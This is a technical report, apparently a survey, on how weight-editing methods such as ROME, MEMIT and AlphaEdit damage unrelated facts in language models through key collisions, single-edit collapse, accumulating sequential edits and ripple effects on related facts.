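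These collisions also affect how to interpret the trend with model size. Hu and colleagues measure it by kurtosis, which is high when rare extreme values account for much of a distribution's spread, and they take higher kurtosis to mean weaker overlap. But suppose that 14 of the 16,256 off-diagonal entries equal 1 and the rest are random with variance 1/d, where d is the key dimension. The kurtosis is then about 610 for GPT-2 Small's key dimension and about 1,010 for GPT-J's, even though both cases have the same 14 collisions. Larger models may therefore have less overlap between most pairs of keys but just as many severe collisions.

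Even without the duplicated university, the exact collisions in GPT-J's first layer bring the mean squared overlap among the 128 subjects to at least 12 times 1/d, so an average from running text would badly underestimate the risk to other names. It is unclear how far this carries over to layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J, because attention has combined the parts of each name by then and Hu and colleagues do not list the largest overlaps for later layers.

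### What specificity tests detect

For each edit, CounterFact includes ten neighbouring prompts about other subjects with the same relation and the same true answer. Meng and colleagues chose these subjects because they expected them to have similar keys, and so to be the most likely to be damaged by the edit. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris might come with prompts about the Louvre. As in the EngramEdit tests, the score is the share of these prompts on which the model still prefers the true answer.

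The neighborhood score measures how often a model still rates the true answer above the edited one when asked about similar subjects. Single ROME edits lowered this score from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0 to 78.9 per cent in GPT-J. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the same edits lowered it to 10.3 per cent. On zsRE, an older benchmark that tests randomly chosen facts instead, ROME left GPT-2 XL's accuracy unchanged at 24.2 per cent.

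This pattern slightly favours similarity-preserving hashing. If overlaps with the neighbours were equally likely to be positive or negative, some edits would push the Louvre towards the new city and others away from it, and the effects would partly cancel. A consistent fall suggests that most overlaps are positive. But CounterFact's neighbours, unlike most facts in zsRE, also share the edited fact's old answer, which makes them sensitive to exactly the change the edit writes. A fair comparison would measure overlaps for neighbours and unrelated facts that have the same answer.

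In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found far more damage when they changed the test slightly, by placing the edited statement before each neighbouring prompt. For example, the statement that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English comes before a sentence about Montesquieu's native language that the model has to complete. In unedited GPT-J, this addition alone lowered the score from 83 to 63 per cent, perhaps because models tend to repeat recent words. After a ROME edit, it lowered the score from 79 to 33 per cent. The edit therefore lowered the score by 4 percentage points without the added statement and by 30 with it.

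Overlapping keys cannot explain the extra 26 points. When Darrieux's name is in the prompt, the layer looks up Darrieux's own key and returns the full new value. Attention in later layers can carry this value to the end of the prompt, whatever the angle between Darrieux's key and Montesquieu's. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports evidence for this route. The more an edit increased attention from the final token to earlier ones, the more probable the edited answer became on prompts where it was wrong. The relationship was strongest for attention to the last token of the edited subject.

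The new values may also be unusually strong. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 XL gave the true answers an average probability of 0.045 before editing, and the new answers 0.87 after it. They then trained a single mask that set a tenth of the edited layer's weights to zero. On 82 per cent of edits it had not been trained on, the mask made the original answer once again more likely than the new one, so these edits had apparently overridden the old facts without erasing them from the model.

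The residual's length matters for collisions because the damage to another fact is the overlap multiplied by the residual. With the same keys, a residual ten times as long shifts every other value ten times as far. A forecast based only on overlaps would miss this difference.

More recent studies question whether the standard scores measure damage at all. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested unedited Llama 3 8B on zsRE. The model's answers agreed with the benchmark's on only about a third of the questions meant to test preservation. Even on those, its wording matched the reference exactly in only 0.5 per cent of cases. CounterFact has the opposite weakness. It compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model's output can change a great deal before the new answer becomes more likely than the old one.

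The same study also varied the strength of a penalty that many editors use, ‖Δkⱼ‖², which is the squared change in the values of other facts when the matrix changes by Δ. The overlap formula predicts this quantity, but the standard scores tracked the penalty's strength only weakly. The study recommends comparing the model's full output distribution before and after an edit, which tracked the penalty much better.

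General ability tests are no substitute for questions written to detect side effects. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) found that most edited versions of Llama 3 8B performed much like the original on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while questions about side effects showed clearer differences between the editing methods. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) links unwanted changes to dense clusters of facts and to closeness to the edit, as expected under similarity-preserving hashing.

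The worst recent figures for ROME come from long series of edits. *ALOE* (2026) reports locality of 0.20 or less on Qwen3-8B, where 1 means the model answers unrelated prompts exactly as before. The series contained up to 1,301 edits, so this figure includes accumulated damage and is weak evidence of what a single edit does.

### When one edit ruins the model

A few single edits do far more harm than these averages suggest. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied each of CounterFact's 21,919 edits to a fresh copy of the model. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text, exceeded 1,000. ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B, at most 0.4 per cent of the edits to any one model. In the worst case for GPT-J, perplexity rose from 50 to about 184,000, and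 accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61 per cent to zero.

The edits looked harmless, such as one that changed the creator of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM. Locality scores could also fail to reflect the collapse. An edit about Apple's software Motion raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL to 6,275 but still had a perfect locality score, while an edit about Vanderbilt University had a locality score of zero and left perplexity unchanged.

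If ROME follows its own formula, an extreme collision, in which one key overlaps with almost everything, can't explain this for a typical key, because the calculation above shows that the squared overlaps have a fixed average. A follow-up by largely the same team, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), found that the official code did not follow the formula. The denominator kᵀC⁻¹k should contain the same key twice, but the code used the subject's key averaged over random preceding texts for one copy and its key with no preceding text for the other. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently identified the same mismatch.

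Usually the two keys are nearly the same and the error does no harm. In the collapse cases, they hardly overlapped. The average denominator was 0.04, compared with 9.60 for normal edits in GPT-2 XL and 12.78 in GPT-J. The numerators differed by at most a factor of about two.

The random baseline shows why this was enough to ruin the whole model. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so a typical unrelated key should receive about 1/80 of an edit. If the denominator is 240 times too small, the update is 240 times too large, and the typical key receives three times the full edit. The same calculation for GPT-J gives 2.5 times. These figures are rough because they assume that the correct denominators in the collapse cases would have been about as large as in normal ones. They suggest that the faulty denominator made the edit enormous, and that small overlaps between keys, which normally do no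 harm, then spread it to nearly every token.

Nearly all the collapse cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token has nothing before it to attend to, and in these two models its key is very different from those of later tokens. In the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens lie an average of 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens, so first tokens have almost the same key whatever the word is. When random text precedes the subject, the subject is no longer the first token and has a quite different key.

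Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapses. In GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity among these cases fell from about 26,000 to 71, close to the original 69. But only 5 per cent of the edits worked, because each edit was stored under the averaged key and the test prompt produced a different key. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the test prompts, all the edits worked.

Llama 2 normally avoids this problem because its input always starts with a special token. Without that token, it collapsed on the same edits as the GPT models. Its own 21 failures involve subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and the cause is still unknown.

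Later averages may hide the same problem. Holmov and colleagues report that ROME edits raised average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 in GPT-2 XL, but only from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 9.46 to 9.59 in LLaMA-3.2 3B. They also mention edits that left GPT-2 XL with a perplexity above one million. A few such collapses could account for most of GPT-2 XL's average increase, since Yang and colleagues found that even the worst of 1,000 normal edits raised perplexity by only 8 per cent.

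### Editing a layer that does not hold the fact

The hashing account treats the edited layer as the place where a fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they used causal tracing to find which layers carried it, then tried ROME at different layers. If an edit has to overwrite the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact.

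Stronger causal tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there, with a correlation of −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME achieved at least 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. Tracing was no better at predicting how well neighbouring facts survived.

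Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information that the model adds in other layers. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer ever held the fact. Their suggestion is compatible with the results of Holmov and colleagues and with the redundant storage that Hochman and colleagues found.

The overlap formula still holds despite this objection, because it describes what the new matrix does to any key, whatever the layer stored before. But it predicts wrong answers less well. If other layers also supply the Louvre's city, a disturbance in one layer must outweigh all of them to change the answer. The edited fact's old answer may be just as redundant, so the editor may need a larger residual to override it, and a larger residual does more damage wherever keys overlap.

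Because the edit itself works at almost any layer, an editor could try to choose a layer for each subject where that subject's key has few close neighbours.

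## How damage grows over many edits

### Adding up the interference

One ROME edit changes every other value the matrix returns by the whitened overlap times the edit's residual. When an editor changes the same matrix many times, these contributions add up. Hu and colleagues derive that after n edits, the value of an unedited fact j has moved by

Σ p(i,j) δᵢ

where δᵢ is the residual of edit i, measured against the matrix as it stood just before that edit. An edited fact suffers in the same way from every later edit, so the oldest edits lose the most.

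How fast the sum grows depends on how far its terms cancel. Suppose that every residual has length r, that overlaps have their typical size of 1/√d, and that the terms are independent with random signs. The squared lengths then add up to nr²/d, and the typical damage is

r √(n/d)

In GPT-J, where d = 16,384, this is about 0.25r after 1,000 edits and r after 16,384. If all the terms pointed the same way, the damage would be nr/√d, which is r after 128 edits and 7.8r after 1,000.

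Even a slight tendency for the terms to point in the same direction greatly increases the damage over many edits. If the average cosine between two terms is c, the damage is r√(n(1 + (n − 1)c)/d). With c = 0.01, it is 0.82r after 1,000 edits and 7.8r after 10,000, which is ten times the damage if the directions were random. Damage grows roughly in proportion to √n for the first few dozen edits and nearly in proportion to n after several hundred, so a short series can't distinguish slightly aligned terms from random ones.

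The overlaps that Hu and colleagues measured average zero, so they don't show the linear accumulation of interference that the paper claims. If the overlaps' signs are also independent from one edit to the next, the total interference after n edits grows as √n.

Even a shift of size r may be too small to change an answer. In the idealised layer with a million facts, swapping one random value for another gives r = 1.4, and only about 1/64 of the accumulated shift lies along any one answer. By the same rough calculation, wrong answers would become common only after several hundred thousand random edits. If an editor ruins a model much sooner, its edits must be very large, push in similar directions, or do damage in some other way.

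### ROME and MEMIT

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, spreads each edit over several neighbouring layers and can write a whole batch of facts at once. In each layer it computes the change

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the keys to edit, R holds their residuals, and K₀ holds a large sample of keys to preserve. Unlike ROME, MEMIT accepts a small error on new facts if this spares the old ones.

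*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT and compared it with ROME on 10,000 facts from zsRE in GPT-J. Efficacy, the score for recalling the new facts, was 26.4 per cent in the unedited model, 96.7 per cent after MEMIT wrote the facts together, and 21.0 per cent after ROME wrote them one after another. On unrelated questions, the unedited model scored 27.0 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent after MEMIT and 0.9 per cent after ROME. The model evidently had the capacity to store the facts, so something about writing them in sequence caused the damage.

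MEMIT also fails when edits are applied in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J and found slow forgetting, then an abrupt loss after about 1,400 edits. The random prediction at that point is only 0.29r.

ROME's early failures are weaker evidence of accumulated damage, because the original code contained the faulty denominator. With that code, about one in 258 CounterFact edits was enough by itself to ruin GPT-J, so a random series of about 180 edits has an even chance of including such an edit, and a series of 1,000 has a 98 per cent chance. A single MEMIT edit is less likely to ruin a model, so collapse under MEMIT is more likely to reflect accumulated damage.

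### Do successive edits agree?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, looked directly for agreement between updates. They made ten successive edits to BLIP2-OPT, a model that processes both images and text. Their editor was MEND, which trains a separate network to turn gradients into weight changes. After each edit, they recorded which weights had changed most. Early edits changed varied sets of weights, but later ones repeatedly changed the same small set, which they call an "edit core". The cosines between updates were mostly positive, and strongly positive among the last edits. Both the overlap in weights and the cosines declined only slowly as the number of edits between two updates grew.

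Positive cosines favour growth in proportion to n. But ten edits are very few, and MEND doesn't use ROME's formula. The study also compares changes to weights, while the sum above is over changes to values. Two weight updates can be similar and still have little effect on a fact whose key is orthogonal to both.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *NAMET*, attribute MEMIT's loss of accuracy in larger batches to "embedding collisions". When they edited 200, 500 and 1,000 CounterFact facts at once in LLaMA 2 7B, accuracy on the edits fell from 98.5 to 90.0 and then 86.8 per cent, while their collision score for keys rose from 0.19 to 0.72. However, this score is a sum over all the edited facts, so it rises with their number even if no two keys move closer together. Dividing by the number of facts gives the mean squared cosine between two keys, which fell from 0.00095 to 0.00072 but was still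 about eight to ten times the random value of 1/d. Edited subjects are therefore more crowded than random keys would be, and a larger batch gives each of them more neighbours.

The individual failures also suggest that crowding matters. Of the 132 edits that failed in the batch of 1,000, 96 had key collision scores in the top half of the batch, compared with 66 expected by chance.

### Forbidding collisions with a list of protected keys

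If overlapping keys cause the damage, an editor could rule out any change that overlaps with keys it wants to protect. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, do this with a modified version of MEMIT:

1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of K₀.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are d directions at right angles to one another. Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the protected keys along that direction.
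3. Discard the directions with eigenvalues above 0.01. The protected keys have almost no component along those that remain, which form an approximate null space.
4. Build a projection matrix P that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the remaining directions. Since PK₀ is close to zero, a weight change of the form ΔP hardly alters the protected values.
5. Choose Δ so that the edited keys return their new values, with one penalty on the size of the change and another on changes to earlier edits.

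The three landmarks from the earlier example show the drawback of protecting facts. Their keys are (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower, (0, 1) for the Colosseum and (0.6, 0.8) for the Prado. ROME's edit to the Prado passes 0.6 of the change to the Eiffel Tower and 0.8 to the Colosseum. If we protect the Eiffel Tower, the edit can use only the direction (0, 1), and the Prado's key has a component of 0.8 along it. Changing the Prado's value in full then takes a larger update, which leaves the Eiffel Tower unchanged but passes 1.25 times the Prado's change to the Colosseum. If we protect the Colosseum as well, no direction is left for the edit, so the Prado can't be changed.

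In general, each independent protected key uses up one dimension. If m of the d dimensions stay free and the other keys are random, the typical overlap with an unprotected fact rises from 1/√d to 1/√m. Protecting 15,360 of GPT-J's 16,384 dimensions would leave 1,024 free, so accumulated damage to unprotected facts would reach r after 1,024 edits instead of 16,384.

A list of 100,000 keys would normally span every dimension. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so its exact null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit can make edits only because its cutoff treats weakly used directions as unused, so every edit slightly disturbs the protected values. In Llama 3 8B, this disturbance grew over 2,000 edits and was often larger than with MEMIT.

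The projection may do very little, and AlphaEdit seems to work mainly by keeping its changes small. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions in Llama 3 8B exceeded the cutoff. Switching off the projection barely changed AlphaEdit's scores, while weakening the penalty on the size of the change made them collapse. When they lowered the cutoff to protect more directions, neighbouring facts survived better but fewer edits succeeded, because the edits needed some of the same directions.

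The shortage of free dimensions gets worse when an editor has to protect several kinds of knowledge. *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a Conflict Index, the share of the smaller null space that is lost when two sets of keys need protection together. If one set leaves 1,000 dimensions free, another leaves 800, and they have 200 in common, the index is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. Liang and colleagues found that models edited with AlphaEdit often lost edits from earlier domains as edits from new domains were added. Their method orders the domains to avoid sharp conflicts and relaxes some of the protection where that isn't enough.

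Other editors extend the protected list as edits accumulate. *EvoEdit* (2025) does this by updating the projection, and Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025) protect the keys of earlier edits when they edit facts in another language (*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*).

### How many edits recent methods sustain

Most current editors are history-aware, meaning that they penalise changes to the values of earlier edits. The BetaEdit study tested such editors on up to 10,000 CounterFact edits, applied one at a time. The BetaEdit method also penalises changes to the protected values, and it recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that the projection covers earlier edits too. An edit counted as recalled only if the new answer was the model's top choice. The last column gives the random prediction, √(n/d) times the residual.

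| Editor | Model | Number of edits | Edits recalled (%) | Predicted damage to an unrelated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, history-aware | Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0.59r |
| MEMIT, history-aware | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0.84r |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 0 | 0.59r |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 5,000 | 95.9 | 0.55r |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 10,000 | 82.6 | 0.78r |
| BetaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 73.2 | 0.84r |
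| BetaEdit | GPT-J | 10,000 | 86.0 | 0.78r |

The prediction doesn't specify when an editor will fail. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B recalled none of its edits at 0.59r, but GPT-J recalled most of its edits at 0.78r. Residuals differ between methods and models, so r isn't the same in every row, but a forecast based only on the number of edits and the size of the layer still leaves out whatever determines the result.

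Testing only whether a model recalls its edits can also miss damage elsewhere. After 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama 3 8B answered 10.2 per cent of neighbouring prompts correctly, down from 21.8 per cent.

Published estimates of how many edits AlphaEdit can handle differ. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), it was stable up to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' refusals of unsafe requests. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEdit fails in Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits. Batch size may explain part of the difference. Suresh and Hariharan's standard set-up writes 100 facts at a time, so 2,000 edits change each matrix only 20 times, whereas Liu and colleagues changed the matrices after every fact.

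At larger scales, the evidence conflicts even more. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over 2 million edits with a method that keeps adjusting its normalisation as the model changes, but it did not evaluate the edited models more broadly at that scale. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) also found UltraEdit stable in most tests of up to 500,000 edits, while scores for MEMIT and AlphaEdit often fell to nearly zero. But *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) found that the general abilities of UltraEdit models declined sharply beyond 20,000 edits, with consistently low success rates. In the FisherEdit experiments, UltraEdit's efficacy on Llama 3 8B was only 52 per cent after 1,000 CounterFact edits, compared with nearly 100 for AlphaEdit. An editor can apparently be called stable because it leaves the model intact, even if it often fails to change the fact.

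The editing method *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) uses hashing deliberately. It leaves the original matrix unchanged and writes edits to a separate one. For each prompt, it finds the largest entries of the key, shuffles their positions by a fixed rule, and lets the edit change only the matching columns. Rephrased prompts select mostly the same columns and unrelated prompts select different ones, as in similarity-preserving hashing. The model uses the separate matrix only if a prompt's columns match those of a stored edit closely enough. Wang and colleagues tested this on up to 7,000 edits and report better overall results than earlier methods.

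### What theory guarantees

Liu and colleagues' *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves upper limits on the norm of the edited matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) after n edits. If an editor ignores earlier edits, each edit can add the same amount, so the limit grows in proportion to n. A history-aware editor makes smaller changes as its list of keys grows. Edit number t can add at most an amount proportional to 1/t, so the total grows no faster than the logarithm of n. If the editor recomputes the solution for all edits together each time, the limit doesn't grow.

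The third approach needs the original weights because the editor computes every key and residual from them. With this approach, Qwen3-8B recalled 91.3 per cent of 10,000 CounterFact edits, and its accuracy on the MMLU exam was 70.5 per cent, down from 72.5 per cent after the first 1,000 edits. This agrees with the earlier finding that refitting a whole MLP preserves facts that editing its weights in place destroys.

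These theorems bound the size of the weights, but not the number of facts lost or the number of edits a model can take before it collapses. They also assume that residuals stay below a fixed length. Liu and colleagues note that this assumption can fail close to collapse, when residuals grow along with the weights.

Linear algebra limits the number of exact edits. The values a matrix with d columns returns for d independent keys determine it completely, so after 16,384 exact edits with independent keys, nothing would remain of the original matrix in GPT-J. The random prediction reaches r at the same number of edits. Methods that accept small errors or use several layers can make more edits, since the right answer only has to score highest.

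The published norms for Qwen3-8B allow a rough test of whether the total update grows in proportion to √n or n. If successive updates are unrelated to each other and to the original weights, the squared norm should rise by a constant amount per edit. In layer 8, the norm was 191 after 1,000 edits, 202 after 5,000 and 214 after 10,000, so its square rose by about 1,080 per thousand edits in the first interval and 1,000 in the second. If the total update had grown in proportion to n, the second rate would have been 2.5 times the first. The nearly constant rate fits √n, but updates that systematically pointed along the original weights would also produce a steady rise. The norms also come from an editor designed to remain stable, so they don't show how editors that collapse behave.

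### Causes other than collisions

Repeated edits can make the edited weights disproportionately large. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) tracked the edited matrices of Llama 3 8B over up to 10,000 edits. Their norm grew to more than ten times its original size with MEMIT and about twice its original size with AlphaEdit, and every edit increased it.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives exponential growth of the squared norm of the weights and finds it in experiments. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Without whitening, one exact edit replaces the old value v with v* at key k and changes the squared norm by (‖v*‖² − ‖v‖²)/‖k‖², so the norm grows only if the new value is longer than the old one. If the new value is always three times as long and keys are random, each edit multiplies the squared norm by about 1 + 8/d. The growth compounds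 because larger weights return longer values, which the next edit lengthens again. In GPT-J, the norm itself would be 1.3 times its original size after 1,000 edits and more than 11 times after 10,000.

This growth can happen even when keys are not crowded, and it makes every collision worse. If r rises with n, the damage r√(n/d) grows faster than √n, even when random signs make the collisions partly cancel.

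Overfitted values have a similar effect. Fang and colleagues argue that earlier editing methods put too much weight on making the new answer certain and too little on preserving old facts. They say this shifts the distribution of hidden vectors, and the shifts accumulate until the model can no longer write coherent sentences. The tests with the edited statement in the prompt suggest that an overfitted value can also do harm without any overlap.

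Edits can also change the inputs to later layers. ROME edits one layer, and since nothing before that layer changes, its keys stay the same. MEMIT edits several layers, so a change in layer 4 of Llama 3 alters the keys that reach layers 5 to 8, and the key for an earlier edit may no longer match the one the editor stored it under. Layers after the edited ones also receive unfamiliar inputs. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that when models collapsed, their hidden vectors had changed in length and direction and lay in a different region.

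General abilities may be especially vulnerable. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix into input-output directions. In Llama 3 8B, the strongest directions were closely tied to general abilities, and repeated edits gradually corrupted them. This could explain why a model loses language ability along with particular facts, but it only describes where the damage occurs, which several causes could produce.

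### Separating the causes

The clearest evidence for collisions comes from an experiment in the BetaEdit study that changed the keys but kept the same editor. The study normally stored each edit under the key at the subject's last token. The experiment instead used the last token of the whole prompt, often a common word such as "is", so many edits had similar keys. After 300 edits with a history-aware editor, Llama 3 8B recalled 54.7 per cent of them with prompt keys and 96.8 per cent with subject keys. After 2,000 edits, the figures were 0 and 95.6 per cent. Overlapping keys can therefore destroy a model quickly, although moving the edit also changes how its value reaches the answer, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

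The same study tested whether history-aware editing helps only because it makes smaller changes. One variant replaced the keys of earlier edits with those of randomly chosen subjects, which restrains the update without protecting the edited facts. Another doubled the strength of MEMIT's general penalty. Both slowed the growth of the weights somewhat but made the edits notably less successful, so protecting the right keys does more than restrain the update. The FisherEdit experiments suggest that restraint matters more than AlphaEdit's projection, since removing the projection changed little and weakening the penalty on the size of the update changed a great deal. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues still protected earlier edits when they removed the projection.

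The timing of weight growth is weaker evidence about whether it causes collapse. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, the weights under history-aware MEMIT grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as recall and general ability collapsed. The growth could have caused the collapse, or a model that was already failing could have produced increasingly large residuals. In an editor that was not history-aware, methods that trim each update after computing it delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

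A researcher could separate the causes by saving every key and residual during a series of edits. Feeding the original keys into the final matrix would show the damage from collisions alone, which should equal Σ p(i,j) δᵢ for ROME. Running the whole edited model on the same prompts would add the effect of shifted inputs. Repeating the series with all residuals scaled to the same length would show how much of the damage came from the residuals' growth.

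## Ripple effects on related facts

Some other facts should change after an edit, though this report has so far counted any such change as damage. Suppose an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. The model should then give the Syrian pound as the currency of his country of citizenship, but still give Los Angeles as his place of birth. When keys overlap, an edit changes other facts whether or not they should change.

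### Six tests for one edit

RippleEdits, the source of the earlier example about Jack and Lily-Rose Depp, tests both kinds of fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built it from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and described it in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They wrote templates and logical rules for 54 relations, which a program used to generate about 19 to 27 questions per edit.

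Four tests cover facts that should change. Logical generalisation covers facts that follow from the edit by a rule. These rules are loose for citizenship. One might expect DiCaprio's main language to become Arabic, but a real person could become Syrian and keep speaking English. Compositionality I checks a fact about the new object, such as Syria's currency, without naming Syria. Compositionality II checks the edited fact through a prompt about another subject, such as a film DiCaprio starred in. Subject aliasing checks the edited fact using another name for the same person.

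The other two tests cover facts that should stay the same. Preservation applies when a relation can have several objects. If the edit adds a Syrian citizenship without removing the American one, the model should still return the American one. Relation specificity covers other facts about the same person, such as his place of birth.

The hash model's predictions depend on keys, not logic. ROME stores an edit under the key at the subject's last token, so in either version of hashing, any question that contains DiCaprio's name should retrieve the whole edit. The edit only pushes the value towards Syria and away from the United States. The two versions make different predictions when a question leaves out the name or uses a different one.

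| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer | Random hashing | Similarity-preserving hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | DiCaprio's main language | Arabic | A push towards "Syria" | The same |
| Compositionality I | Currency of the country he is a citizen of | Syrian pound | A push towards "Syria", which a later lookup may turn into the currency | The same |
| Compositionality II | Citizenship of the lead actor in *The Revenant* | Syria | No change | Change only if the film's key is close to the actor's |
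| Subject aliasing | Citizenship of Leonardo Wilhelm DiCaprio | Syria | No change | Syria |
| Preservation | His other citizenship | United States | Damage, because the key is the same | The same |
| Relation specificity | His place of birth | Los Angeles | Damage, because the key is the same | The same |

These predictions assume that the key depends only on the name. RippleEdits prompts often put the relation before the name, as in "The date of birth of …", so attention can mix the relation into the key. If a model combined the name and relation into a single address, random hashing would also protect DiCaprio's place of birth.

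Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. Averaged over three sets of edits, ROME on GPT-2 XL scored 26.5 per cent on logical generalisation, 37.9 on compositionality I, 37.7 on compositionality II and 37.6 on relation specificity. Every combination of model and method scored at least 86.8 per cent on subject aliasing. Preservation is harder to judge because the benchmark has only about one preservation question for every two edits.

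The alias result counts against pure random hashing, although many aliases share words with the usual name, so similar spelling may explain it. The relation specificity result means that, after an edit, GPT-2 XL got wrong more than 60 per cent of the other facts about the subject that it had got right before. On CounterFact, whose neighbouring prompts concern other subjects, a ROME edit lowered the same model's score on those prompts by less than three percentage points. Sharing a key with the edited fact therefore seems far more harmful than having a similar one. But RippleEdits is also the stricter test, because the model has to produce the answer, not just rate it as more likely than one alternative.

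Edits were much less likely to carry through to logical consequences when the subject was popular. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalisation scored 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more connected facts, all of which would need to change.

They also sorted 200 failures after ROME edits in each of three models. The models gave the original answer in only 20.5 to 27 per cent of cases. In the rest, they avoided answering, with words such as "unknown", or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. If consequences were stored in separate slots, one would expect the original answer much more often. However, the sample covers the whole benchmark, including facts that the edit should leave unchanged. The original answer to those counts as a success, so these percentages probably understate how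 often a consequence keeps its old answer.

Models do much better when the new fact is in the prompt. In LLaMA 7B, starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights, beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model can evidently work out many consequences of a fact it has just read, so the way ROME stores the fact must be part of the problem.

### Gradient similarity

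Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, whose main example is DiCaprio's change of citizenship, tried to predict which related facts an edit would reach. Their measure, GradSim, compares the gradients of two facts:

GradSim(i, j) = cos(∇P(aᵢ | qᵢ), ∇P(aⱼ | qⱼ))

Here P(a | q) is the probability that the model answers question q with a, and its gradient ∇P measures how much a small change in each weight would change this probability. A value near 1 means that the same weight changes would make both answers more likely.

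Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT. For each related question, they recorded how often the right new answer appeared in 50 sampled responses and how much its log-probability had risen. On the four tests where facts should change, the correlation between these measures and GradSim reached 0.85. The data form two clusters, which they think probably correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim barely tracks the differences within each cluster.

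Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability on the two tests where facts should stay the same. This is the more important result for collateral damage, because if edits spread through shared weights, a preserved fact with a similar gradient should change more than one with a different gradient. They conclude that GradSim is specific to wanted changes, but the weights contain nothing that distinguishes wanted changes from unwanted ones.

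Their examples of misplaced answers fit the memory picture better. After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated sentences had very similar gradients, and their likelihoods changed almost proportionally. Because "not" comes after the name, it can't affect the key, so both sentences retrieve the same edit.

The hash-table analogy predicts over-ripple errors, in which the model gives the edited answer to a different question. For example, it answers "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. For such questions, the edit's gradient was much closer to the gradient for the edited answer than to the gradient for the right answer.

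In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, edits made in one language also failed to carry over to the other, and gradients for the same fact in the two languages had a similarity near zero. Qin and colleagues link all three failures to low GradSim, but in the negation case GradSim was high. More accurately, edits spread where gradients align, even when the result makes no sense.

### How often preserved facts change

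Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure the two kinds of ripple separately in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. The positive ripple rate is the share of facts needing an update that the model answers correctly after the edit. The negative ripple rate is the share of facts that should stay the same but that the model answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it.

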